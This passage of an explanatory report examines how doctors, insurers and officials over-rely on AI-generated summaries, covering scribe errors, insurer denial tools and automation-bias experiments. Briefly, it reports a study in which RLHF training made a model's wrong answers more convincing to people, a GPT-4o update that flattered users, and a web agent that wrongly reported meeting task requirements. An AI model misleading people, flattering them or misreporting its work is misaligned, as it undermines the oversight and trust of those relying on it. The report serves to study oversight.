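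A larger trial will provide little evidence about whether doctors check the summaries. UCLA's trial, registered as *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, randomly assigns 284 outpatient doctors in Los Angeles to receive chart summaries or work as usual for 90 days. Epic makes the record system they use. The trial began in February 2026, was still listed as in progress in April, and appears to have no published results yet. Its main outcome is doctors' perceived workload, and its other outcomes include time, burnout and patients' experience. None measures whether the summaries are accurate or whether doctors open the notes behind them. Data on accuracy and checking would be valuable because the chart summaries that Kahl and colleagues studied are part of a standard function now spreading across the United States.

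### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

When choosing AI scribes that health professionals in Ontario, Canada, could buy, the province's procurement agency gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran their own software on the recordings and submitted the notes, which medical professionals checked against the recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the results for the 20 approved products.

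| Problem in the notes | Products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one note | 17 |
| Missed mental-health details in both notes | 6 |

The invented content included blood tests that nobody had mentioned and a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Nine of the 20 products invented content, but that doesn't mean 45% of notes contained inventions, because each product wrote two notes. Eleven products missed mental-health details in one note and six missed them in both, so 23 of the 40 notes lacked some of those details.

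The test was small, with only two recordings, and products have changed since. Real performance could also have been worse than the results suggest, because bidders produced the notes unobserved and could have run a recording several times and submitted the best version. They did have to declare that they hadn't edited the notes.

The audit was written by people, and its opening summary is milder than its body. The summary says that evaluators found inaccuracies in the notes from "most" of the approved products, while the body says all 20. A chart in the body puts the number of products with incomplete information at six, and the figure of 17 appears only in the text below it. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, put omissions at 30% in its account of the findings, which matches the chart's six out of 20. Someone who read only that account would think omissions were much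 rarer than someone who read the audit's text would.

The province left most of the checking to the doctors. Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score, and a product could score zero on it and still win approval. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to review each note, but the software wasn't required to make them confirm that they had.

Many doctors who use AI scribes notice errors. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 British family doctors in August 2025, of whom 141 used scribes. Among these users, 32% said errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. Yet 80% spent less time on documentation, 70% felt less mental strain, and 55% thought the scribe's notes were better than their usual ones. These views are compatible because a note can contain an error and still be more complete than one typed in a hurry.

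A survey can't count errors that doctors miss. Some of the errors they report are hard to overlook, such as a contraceptive prescription for a male patient, which AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* describes. A wrong dose would be easier to miss.

### Patients who catch the errors

Patients in England have found some AI scribe errors by reading their own records. In July 2026, Healthwatch England, the country's official patient watchdog, published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, which combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories from patients. Several of these patients had found errors that a health professional had missed. One, who was also a health professional, recognised a false diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it and called it a typo.

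*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further cases from the watchdog. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told they had the damage. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had advised a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

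Patients, like asylum claimants, know what was said, and in England they can often read their notes in an app. But they may not know they have a reason to read them. Nearly 90% of people in the poll who had had a recent appointment were unaware of any scribe, though in many cases there may not have been one. Patients who are very ill or who struggle with medical English are also less likely to read their notes closely.

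The 44 stories came from people who chose to send them in, so they can't show how common these errors are. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians do. Ordinary records also contain errors. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* reports an earlier survey for Healthwatch England, in which people mentioned missing diagnoses and treatments as well as wrong personal details.

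### The man who was invited to a diabetic eye screening

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, although he didn't have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the mistake through the man's records.

The patient had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His family doctor's practice used Annie, a tool from Anima Health that reads incoming documents and suggests a summary for staff to review. An entry from around that time, marked as generated by Annie, described chest pain and "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", along with type 2 diabetes and several medicines with their doses. It didn't mention tonsillitis, and it gave the source as "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

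According to a health service representative, the staff member who reviewed the summary spotted the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The saved diagnosis presumably led to the screening invitation.

The man thought the letter was an administrative error. The next day, at a routine blood test he had already booked, the nurse questioned the diagnosis. They looked through his history together and found the AI summaries. He then requested his full records and found the entry that had introduced the diabetes diagnosis.

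The representative called this a one-off human error. That is accurate about the saving, but the practice's safeguard depended on one person who could be interrupted. The reviewer had checked the summary and seen that it was wrong, so this was not over-reliance on the reviewer's part, and a log would have recorded a successful review.

The screening service relied on the record, probably with good reason. An unnecessary invitation does little harm, and tracing every diagnosis back to a hospital letter would take a lot of time. A doctor treating the man in an emergency would have risked far more by trusting the same entry, which wrongly recorded heart disease and listed the wrong medicines. The entry's best warning sign was the absurd hospital address, which someone who received only the diagnosis would not have seen.

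### When one summary becomes the source for the next

In the London case, an AI summary became part of the record, which other readers and AI tools treat as their source. The same could happen with the invented advice about Prozac. If the doctor signs the note without noticing the error, a chart-summary tool could, a year later, list Prozac among the patient's medicines and link to the signed note. The next doctor could follow the link, find the sentence and be satisfied. But the note she checked is also a summary, and the recording of the conversation it came from may no longer exist.

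The automated checks at Duke and Stanford would also pass the claim, because they test whether the record supports it. Their error rates therefore measure how accurately a tool repeats the record, not whether the record is correct. This gap matters more when the data come from another institution, because the reader may not know who wrote them. More than half of ChatEHR sessions drew on such data.

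Each later note that copies the Prozac entry makes the error more convincing. Suppose three clinicians in turn each had an independent one-in-three chance of catching it, about the rate at which doctors caught planted errors in drafted replies. All three would miss it about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because only the first clinician was present at the conversation and each later one sees more notes that repeat the error.

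Doctors created chains like this before AI. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* notes that hospital courses have become longer, more repetitive and less accurate, and that doctors under pressure carry old passages forward without editing them. AI drafts might help. When doctors in that study revised hospital courses for 100 admissions to meet a quality standard, they changed 31.5% of the AI text on average and 44.8% of the text by other physicians. The study concludes that the AI versions were better, but the percentages alone can't rule out that doctors made fewer edits because they read fluent text less carefully.

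None of the studies of live deployments tracked errors from one summary to the next, so it is unknown how often errors carry over. Correcting such an error is also harder than finding it. A practice can fix its own record, but any hospital or screening service that has already copied the diagnosis has to correct its own copy, and may not know that it needs to.

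## Field evidence from insurers

The false diabetes diagnosis in the London patient's record led only to an unnecessary letter. In the United States, an error in a record can also determine whether an insurer pays for treatment. Health insurers there employ nurses and doctors to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, a process called *utilisation review*. If they do this before the treatment, it is called *prior authorisation*. Software may now read the patient's file before they do.

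### One request on its way to a signature

Suppose a cardiologist asks an insurer to pay for an implantable heart monitor for a woman who keeps fainting. The insurer covers the implant only for patients who have already worn an external monitor for 30 days without finding the cause. She has done so, but the only proof is a scanned letter on page 212 of her 300-page file.

Staff at the cardiologist's office put the request together. According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), insurers can't look into patients' records directly and depend on what these staff, who often lack clinical training, send them. If the office leaves the letter out, nobody at the insurer can find it.

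Suppose the office sends all 300 pages. A tool extracts the woman's diagnoses and earlier tests, writes a one-page summary and compares it with the insurer's criteria. It can't read the scanned letter, so it writes "no external monitoring documented" in the summary, and the comparison shows one criterion unmet. A nurse sees this and refers the case to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, and the director signs the denial.

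| Who could open the file | When | What discourages them |
|---|---|---|
| Office staff | Before sending the request | They may not know which criterion will matter |
| Nurse | On seeing the unmet criterion | Referring the case is quicker than searching 300 pages, and a doctor will look at it anyway |
| Medical director | Before signing | The tool and the nurse seem to agree, and other cases are waiting |
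| The woman or her cardiologist | After the denial letter | An appeal takes time, and the letter may not explain what was missing |

The nurse and the director can each count on the other to have read the file. If the nurse read only the summary, her referral adds no evidence beyond what the summary contains. A mistake in the woman's favour would be even less likely to be noticed, because the nurse could approve the request without a doctor seeing it.

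UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a similar division of work at its subsidiary naviHealth, which reviews stays in nursing facilities. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. About 122 medical directors, one for about every 16 coordinators, decide the cases that may end in a denial. The filing doesn't include caseloads, but if every coordinator referred one case a day, a director working eight hours would have 30 minutes for each case and would need five hours to read 300 pages at a minute a page.

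Insurers also expect AI to save money. The Daily Record's *Insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle over charges* (2026) reports that UnitedHealth has said AI could save it nearly $1 billion in 2026. Some of that may come from paperwork that involves no medical judgment, but having a reviewer read every file in full reduces the saving.

### Doctors' signatures on automatic matches

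The tool in this example summarizes one patient's record. The two best-known disputes about insurers' software involve other kinds of tools. Cigna's PxDx automatically matches the codes on a claim against a list, while UnitedHealth's nH Predict uses other patients' histories to make predictions about a patient. Neither dispute is evidence of how often summaries mislead reviewers, but both are relevant to whether doctors sign denials without opening the file.

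In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's PxDx system compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the insurer accepted for it. When they didn't match, the claim went to a medical director for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches, without seeing any patient records. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

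At that rate, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It described the system as a way to pay routine claims faster, and said the reviews happen after treatment, so patients don't lose care. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims* said the press had "grossly mischaracterized" a simple tool. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

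Even before PxDx, Cigna was not reading claims carefully, at least for cheaper tests. Former executives told ProPublica that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process in the usual way, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, having until then paid every claim for it without review. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. With PxDx, Cigna could also deny claims without anyone opening the files, and it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal such a denial.

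If AI summaries make reviews much cheaper, insurers may start reviewing requests they used to approve without reading. More patients would then face a possible denial, even if each reviewer were as careful as before.

A reviewer who opens the patient's record can still make a poor decision. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor insured through Cigna, appealed when the company's PxDx system blocked payment for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though van Terheyden's doctor had discovered one through this test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided that it had been necessary.

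Patients suing Cigna allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) that the insurer promised them decisions by physicians but gave them "superficial rubber-stamping". The court let two of their three claims proceed, which doesn't establish that the allegations are true. The patients asked in October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

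### A prediction that can set the date of a review

nH Predict estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. The plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment to stop paying for care. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* describes their further allegation that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the estimates. The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65.

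UnitedHealth denies this. It says in its filing that only physicians deny care, after reviewing the individual patient's clinical information and without relying on nH Predict. It describes the tool as a planning aid, used for example to arrange home care before a patient leaves. naviHealth also reviews care for other insurers, so this account of human review comes from a vendor as well as an insurer.

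The same filing says that coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs care, though they make the final choice using their clinical judgment. So the prediction could affect the outcome even if every doctor ignored it. If a short estimate leads to a review a week earlier, a doctor who read the file but never saw the estimate may end the patient's coverage a week earlier.

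The plaintiffs' most quoted figure is a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that this is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients allegedly appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, about two would be appealed and about two reversed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be applied to the other 998 denials, though it doesn't show that they were right either.

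In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern whether the company broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors, and records of how it evaluated and disciplined relevant staff. The order does not settle whether the tool determines coverage.

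It also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth started using both together, the rise can't be attributed to nH Predict alone. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until the end of 2026 to ask for a class action and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 2027.

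### The Stanford study of AI in coverage decisions

*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) deals with summaries more directly. It draws on surveys of insurers, a review of vendors' products and the Stanford team's own assessments of tools at the university's hospitals.

Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorisation requests from 2019 to 2023, so software that approved the clear cases at once would save most patients a wait and leave reviewers more time for difficult ones. AI could also help a doctor's office attach the right evidence and draft an appeal if the insurer still refused. In one study of Medicare Advantage plans, nearly 82% of appeals succeeded, which suggests that many denials were wrong or resulted from missing paperwork, whether or not AI was involved.

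They worry that summaries may give reviewers "preconceived notions" of the right answer before the reviewers judge a possible denial. Shoppers and people searching the web showed the same anchoring. Insurers' claims staff also often lack clinical expertise and face extreme time pressure.

Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests "without an AI tool having curated a summary of the file" and having recommended a denial. The woman with the fainting spells would then be protected from a reviewer who had read "no external monitoring documented" before opening her file. But a director with half an hour to search 300 pages without the tool may not reach page 212 either. Letting the tool list the relevant pages but withhold its conclusions might work better, although it would leave out the letter if it couldn't read it.

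In a 2024 survey of 93 insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, 37% said they used AI for prior authorisation and 56% for utilisation management as a whole. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) gives 68% and 71%, but those figures cover companies selling individual medical insurance and include companies that were only exploring such uses. Neither set of figures separates tools that summarize files from other tools.

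The field evidence also doesn't show what insurers' reviewers read. Mello and colleagues say there is little concrete evidence on how well these tools work, and Mello says insurers haven't shared the data that would support their claims of benefit. The claim that reviewers over-rely on AI summaries is therefore inferred from other fields, mainly from two experiments in which doctors followed wrong diagnoses or sent flawed drafts. The comparison is reasonable because insurers' medical directors are also doctors. But medical directors judge patients they have never met, and their employers save money when they deny coverage. Neither experiment reproduced those conditions.

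### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has long required prior authorisation for very few services. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in six states, covering selected services it considers prone to waste or misuse, such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. Private companies review the requests using AI. Medicare says that licensed clinicians, not software, make every decision to refuse a request. It pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a reason to search less thoroughly for evidence in the patient's favour.

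One contractor in Medicare's WISeR pilot approved 47% of the requests it decided in Washington state up to 30 March, according to a white paper described by HEALTH CARE un-covered. The advocacy group behind the paper wants Medicare to end the pilot. The rate is far below the 93% in Medicare Advantage, but WISeR targets services Medicare already suspects are overused, and doctors were still learning what to submit. The approval rate also doesn't show whether the clinicians who refused the other 53% had opened the records.

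### What the law requires of the reviewer

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may do that, by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Medscape reports that under similar federal rules, Medicare Advantage plans can't rely on an algorithm instead of considering the patient's circumstances, and a physician or another suitable professional must review any denial based on medical necessity.

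Some states require less. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes a 2025 Texas law as prohibiting automated denials "without human oversight". An insurer could argue that a doctor who approves a batch of 50 denials is overseeing them. California's wording leaves less room for that argument, but a director who reads an AI summary of the clinical history could still claim to have considered the history.

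Proving otherwise would require a record of what the director opened. SB 1120 lets regulators inspect the AI tools, but it doesn't expressly require insurers to log which pages a reviewer viewed. Mello and colleagues note that the federal rules don't require Medicare Advantage plans to have a process for ensuring they meet the AI standards.

Even a good log would miss some summaries. In a summer 2026 survey of 70 executives by the vendor Cotiviti and MedCity News, 60% of the insurers said employees used AI tools the company hadn't authorised (Rosanes, 2026, *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it*). A nurse who pastes a patient's file into an ordinary chatbot gets a summary that the insurer's own system never records.

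### Life and disability underwriting

A life insurer may ask an applicant's doctors for medical records, which can run to hundreds of pages. An underwriter uses them to decide whether to offer a policy and at what price. AI tools can condense the records into a dated list of illnesses, medicines and test results, often with links to the source pages. Disability insurers can use the same kind of summary to judge whether a claimant can still work.

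An underwriter has an obvious reason to open the file when the summary lists something that would raise the price, such as a heart attack, but much less reason when it lists nothing like that and the applicant is waiting for an offer. If the summary leaves out a referral to a cardiologist for palpitations on page 180, the underwriter may offer the standard price without opening the file.

When a summary leaves out an applicant's illness, the insurer itself bears much of the loss, unlike in utilisation review, so it has good reason to pay for checks on omissions. It has less reason to check for illnesses the applicant never had. If the summary attributes a father's heart attack to the applicant, she may pay too much or be refused a policy, and the insurer may never find out.

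Some life insurers that issue policies without a medical examination also put a random sample of applicants through full underwriting and compare the results. They could measure errors from AI summaries the same way, by having a second underwriter read a random sample of files in full, without the summary. To estimate how often reading only the summary changes a decision, the insurer would take the share of decisions that differed and subtract the share that differ when two underwriters both read the full file.

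## What strengthens or weakens the tendency

Researchers have tested several possible reasons why a flawed summary may mislead one official but not another, including the reader's experience, workload and the effort that checking takes. Most of their experiments used medical images, simulated cockpits or puzzles, and few put a summary above a longer text, so applying the results to layered reports takes some guesswork.

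### Experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment with 27 radiologists who believed an AI system was helping them read mammograms. For each image, the supposed system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Mammograms rated correctly | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
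|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that judged its radiologists on ordinary cases couldn't have told which ones would resist a bad suggestion. Even the very experienced group got most of the cases with bad suggestions wrong. The radiologists did not read any images without suggestions, so part of the drop in accuracy may have come from those images being harder.

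Experience seems to protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its failures to flag something. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as clearly normal without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as clearly normal in both cases.

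AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes what happened when the AI missed a cancer. The typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking showed that readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A missing mark on an image gives the reader no reason to look, and neither does an age limit missing from page 1 of a report.

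These radiologists had the image in front of them, whereas a cardiologist who reads only the summary line "safe in adults" has much less to apply her experience to.

Someone can also examine the evidence correctly and still follow the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee radiologists wrong estimates of cancer risk from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where they had rated the image correctly, they changed their plan for the patient to match the wrong estimate. Similarly, the health official could notice that only nineteen patients were over 65 and still approve the monitor because page 1 recommends it.

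Wrong suggestions were far more common in these experiments than they should be in a working clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers. People who tend to follow the AI can still get better results overall if the AI is right often enough.

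### Accountability

People might check more if they have to answer for the result. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this with students who flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference to their performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that an employer can produce the same effect with a new rule.

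Accountability may help most when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but only when they were not held accountable. AI summaries are presumably right more often than either aid, so accountable readers have fewer errors to catch.

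Accountability can make people more certain without making them more accurate. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment on managerial decisions, participants who were held accountable paid closer attention to the research they received, and gave more weight to their own judgment when that research contained little information about the problem. They were also more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate.

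None of these experiments involved an AI summary. The tendency probably depends a great deal on what managers hold people accountable for. An official has a reason to open the trial if she has to explain how she knows the monitor is safe at 80, but a reason not to if she has to explain why ten files are late.

### Rare errors and heavy workloads

People tend to miss things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen. When 50% of the screens contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When 1% did, they missed 30%, largely because they stopped looking sooner. If 5% of summaries are flawed, readers may likewise stop looking for flaws early, although reading a report differs from scanning a picture.

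*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that sorting mammograms by risk could have the reverse effect. A radiologist given a list with many cancers may unconsciously change how readily she flags an image. A health authority that sent its riskiest AI reports to one team might make that team more suspicious too.

An aid that behaves consistently can also make people less vigilant. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people flew a simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when it varied.

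General distrust of an automated aid isn't enough to prevent errors. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes a test of 80 students, half of whom had an aid that announced events on a simulated flight and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.9 of them. Yet they underestimated its reliability, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were.

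On six other occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these events, while students without it missed 0.2. Across all 100 events, however, students with the aid did better, with 89 correct responses against 84. An institution that looked only at the total would have been right to adopt the aid but would not have noticed the new kind of error.

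Complacency depended on workload in the engine-gauge experiment. People detected the system's failures well when they only had to monitor the gauges, and became complacent only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. More time also helps. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that people given more seconds for each decision were less likely to stay with an AI's wrong prediction.

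Those decisions took seconds, while a layered report might need half an hour. The effect seems likely to be at least as large for reports, because an official who reads the trial has to leave other files untouched.

### The effort of checking

The reading rule implies that people will check more when checking takes less effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

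Explaining the suggestion did little to reduce over-reliance when the maze was easy, because people could check the suggestion just as quickly without the explanation. In hard mazes, an explanation reduced over-reliance if it made checking the suggestion easier than solving the maze alone. Explanations that took a lot of effort to follow helped less. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money. These results fit the rule, but anyone can see whether a path runs through a wall, while recognizing that nineteen patients are too few takes knowledge that an explanation may not supply.

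*HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that comes closer to a layered report. It shows the web pages behind an AI agent's answer and uses GPT-5.4 to highlight the relevant passages. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the tool for four answers and ordinary source links for the other four.

| | Source links | Highlighted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reach a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
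| Correct answer when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Correct answer when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The tool clearly saved time. Its advantage on wrong answers was two trials out of 28, which could easily be chance, but confidence rose by more than a point.

Participants looked at the highlighted pages every time, unlike the Google users, who hardly ever opened a cited source. But a researcher was watching them, and their task was to submit the right answer. In half of the successful checks with the tool, they never looked beyond the pages it had selected. In a separate test, the tool found 86% of the pages that mattered. If the monitor trial's table of ages were in the 14% it missed, an official could check everything the tool showed her and not know the table existed.

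*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested AI summaries of medical records in which clicking a sentence opens the original note and highlights the matching line. Between November 2023 and January 2024, 46 doctors and medical students tried the interface on invented patients and gave it an average of 86 out of 100 for usability.

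The study did not measure whether users found errors or how fast they checked. All three authors own shares in the company that developed the interface, so a favourable rating from its users is fairly weak evidence.

The software links each summary sentence to the line in the note that is closest in meaning, and labels the sentence "verified" if the similarity is at least 0.70. This is also a concern, because "safe in adults" is so similar to "safe in adults under 65" that the software might well label the summary "verified" despite the missing age limit. A reader who clicked the link would at least see the missing words, but one who saw only the label would have been better off without it.

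### Whether links reassure readers who don't open them

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Since random citations don't support an answer, their presence alone must have reassured people. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

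In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that sources reduced reliance on a language model's wrong answers in a study of 308 people. Links can help readers who open them but still reassure those who don't, so their overall effect would depend on how many people click. The share who clicked varied greatly between Google and a newspaper's website.

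Even people who look through the evidence can end up overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a better interface for reviewing the work of a web-browsing agent. It lists what the task required and what the agent assumed, and links each item to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged answers from an agent running on GPT-5, half with this interface and half with the agent's ordinary log.

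Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface. The published averages imply that the whole gain came from better judgments of right answers, because participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. They also found errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271.

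With only 12 participants, the study can't rule out a useful improvement in accuracy. The researchers also wrote the list of requirements by hand and relied on the agent's account of which ones it had met, so the interface showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement. Real systems could easily make the same mistake, since the AI that wrote the answer would often write the checklist too.

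In an earlier round of the research, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed sensible. One wrote that the steps "seem logical". A summary that explains how the AI searched for trials could have the same effect, because the reader may judge the plan and miss an error in how the AI carried it out.

### Making readers think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to interrupt the habit of accepting an AI's suggestion. They asked 199 people to cut a meal's carbohydrates by choosing one ingredient to replace, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simply explaining the suggestion did.

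Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would tend to reject them. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't.

The results with language models are less promising. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer for some, with its uncertain parts highlighted for others, and for the rest in a form that made them work out the answer themselves. These changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. Readers who distrust every summary because they can't tell which are sound will reject some good ones.

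A reminder to check is easy to add but may not help. In a second experiment by Skitka, half of the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, but the reminder had no effect on their errors. The traffic lights that helped doctors notice wrong diagnoses gave a different signal for each case, which may be why they worked better.

An official who opens a report to form a view of a wearable monitor will find it hard to decide about it before reading. She could still write down beforehand who will wear it and what would stop her approving it. If "patients over 65" were on her list, she would know to look for them on page 1 and would more easily notice if they were missing. No one seems to have tested this with long AI reports.

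### Wording and style

Readers may rely less on a summary that expresses uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

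Expressions of doubt help only if they appear where the errors are. If a system hedges every sentence, readers can't tell which ones to check. If it has already lost the age limit, nothing prompts it to hedge "safe in adults".

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when those explanations were no more accurate. The 60 pages beneath the official's summary might therefore reassure her even if she doesn't read them, though the study tested much shorter explanations.

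Training may also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, the model was no better at answering, but people accepted its wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often.

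Other researchers later reviewed the study's code and argued that bugs in the training caused much of this effect. The effect did not appear when they corrected one of the experiments. The study's models are also obsolete. But the concern remains. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, and later attributed the flattery partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattery and convincing errors are different problems, but both can result from rewarding answers that people like.

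The layout of a summary might matter too. In an experiment for the thesis *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, Profeti and Pinzauti had 24 people read scientific articles with AI summaries and 12 read them without. The people with summaries scored higher on multiple-choice questions, 60% to 51%, but recalled no more of the articles unprompted.

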